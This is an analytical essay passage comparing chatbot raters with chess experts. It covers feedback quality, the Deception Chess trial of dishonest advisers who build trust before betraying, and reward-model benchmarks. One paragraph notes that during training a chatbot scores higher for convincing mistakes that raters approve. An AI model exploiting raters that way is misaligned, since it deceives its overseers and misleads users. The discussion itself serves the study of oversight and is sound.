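The case for expecting larger errors from raters than from chess players rests on how people acquire expertise. Daniel Kahneman had documented errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition served them well, but they agreed more than they had expected about when experts' intuitions can be trusted. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have learned them through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

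Chess meets both conditions unusually well. Masters are estimated to need about 10,000 hours of practice and to recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. A player who overlooks a threat usually finds out within a few moves, whereas a rater who approves a wrong answer about medicine or law usually doesn't find out at all. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that people with real skill at one task often have none at a related one. For example, auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud.

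Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands and gave them the disease, which seemed to confirm his intuition. A company that grades its raters by how often they agree with each other will likewise teach them to make the popular choice, whether or not it is right.

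These arguments are good reasons to expect more error from raters, but not necessarily more systematic error. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality test results. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's diagnoses and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves, because they applied each clinician's rules consistently. A reward model can remove inconsistency in the same way, so if raters' additional error is mostly random, enough data will remove most of it.

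Chess and Go experts also share mistakes despite good feedback, such as the corner sequences that Go professionals abandoned. The games give clear feedback about large errors but poor feedback about small ones, and raters comparing two good answers also get poor feedback about small errors.

### Judging finished answers

A rater compares existing answers, while a chess player has to find a move against an opponent with a clock running. The rater's task could be easier, since recognizing a good solution is often easier than producing one. The evidence from chess does not clearly support this, because Salant and Spenkuch's participants misjudged the moves they were shown far more often than players blunder in games.

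A rater may also get an explanation along with the answer. An informal trial called *Deception Chess* tested whether a weaker player could use advice from stronger players when some of it was dishonest. The weaker player, rated roughly 800 to 900, had three advisers rated roughly 1500 to 1600, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. The opponent was a computer program that the organizer estimated at 1200 to 1300. Someone rated 850 would normally score about 9% against it.

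The player won, and reported that judging whether a suggested move was good was much easier than finding one. The player also treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign. However, the player was 70% sure that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. That adviser had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray the player later, but the game ended too soon. The honest adviser once recommended a queen move that was a serious mistake, and a dishonest adviser argued against it by inventing a danger that turned out to be real.

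The organizer arranged only two games, and in this one the opponent gave away material several times, so the result is weak evidence of how well people can supervise more capable advisers. But it shows that someone can choose well among suggestions while being wrong about which adviser to trust, so a rater's success at picking good answers is not evidence that they would notice a dishonest source.

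People who rate chatbot answers also face some of the time pressure and opposition that chess and Go players do. Wen and colleagues' raters had strict time limits, and many votes on public websites probably take a minute or less. During training, the chatbot acts partly as an opponent, because it gets a higher score for any answer that raters would approve, including a convincing mistake.

### When there is no true value

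Many requests have no single best answer. RewardBench 2 includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A good reward model should prefer all seven to any wrong answer and score them about equally. The model with the highest overall score on the benchmark scored 81% on these questions. In chess, too, several moves often hold a draw, so the comparison with language does not fail just because a request has several equally good answers.

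No proof or test could establish which of two poems, or two pieces of advice on a difficult conversation, is better, so most of the measured errors in reward models come from mathematics, programming and factual questions. Yet developers most need reward models for tasks whose answers can't be checked. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning, advises developers to make a task checkable by a program whenever they can and to use a learned reward for the rest, such as open-ended helpfulness.

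For some tasks, the target is the user's preference. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can predict what a particular person wants. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.37 with their results in reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks of personal preference. If someone wants short answers, a reward model that favors short answers for that person is accurate, and averaging many people's preferences would make it less accurate. The closest parallel in chess is practical value, which also depends on the player.

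But even if the target is human preference, some biases are still errors. People who vote for a confident wrong answer usually want a correct one and can't tell that they haven't got it. Showing raters the correct answer after they vote and letting them vote again could separate taste from error. Votes that changed would have been mistakes by the raters' own standard, while a preference for shorter answers would probably remain.
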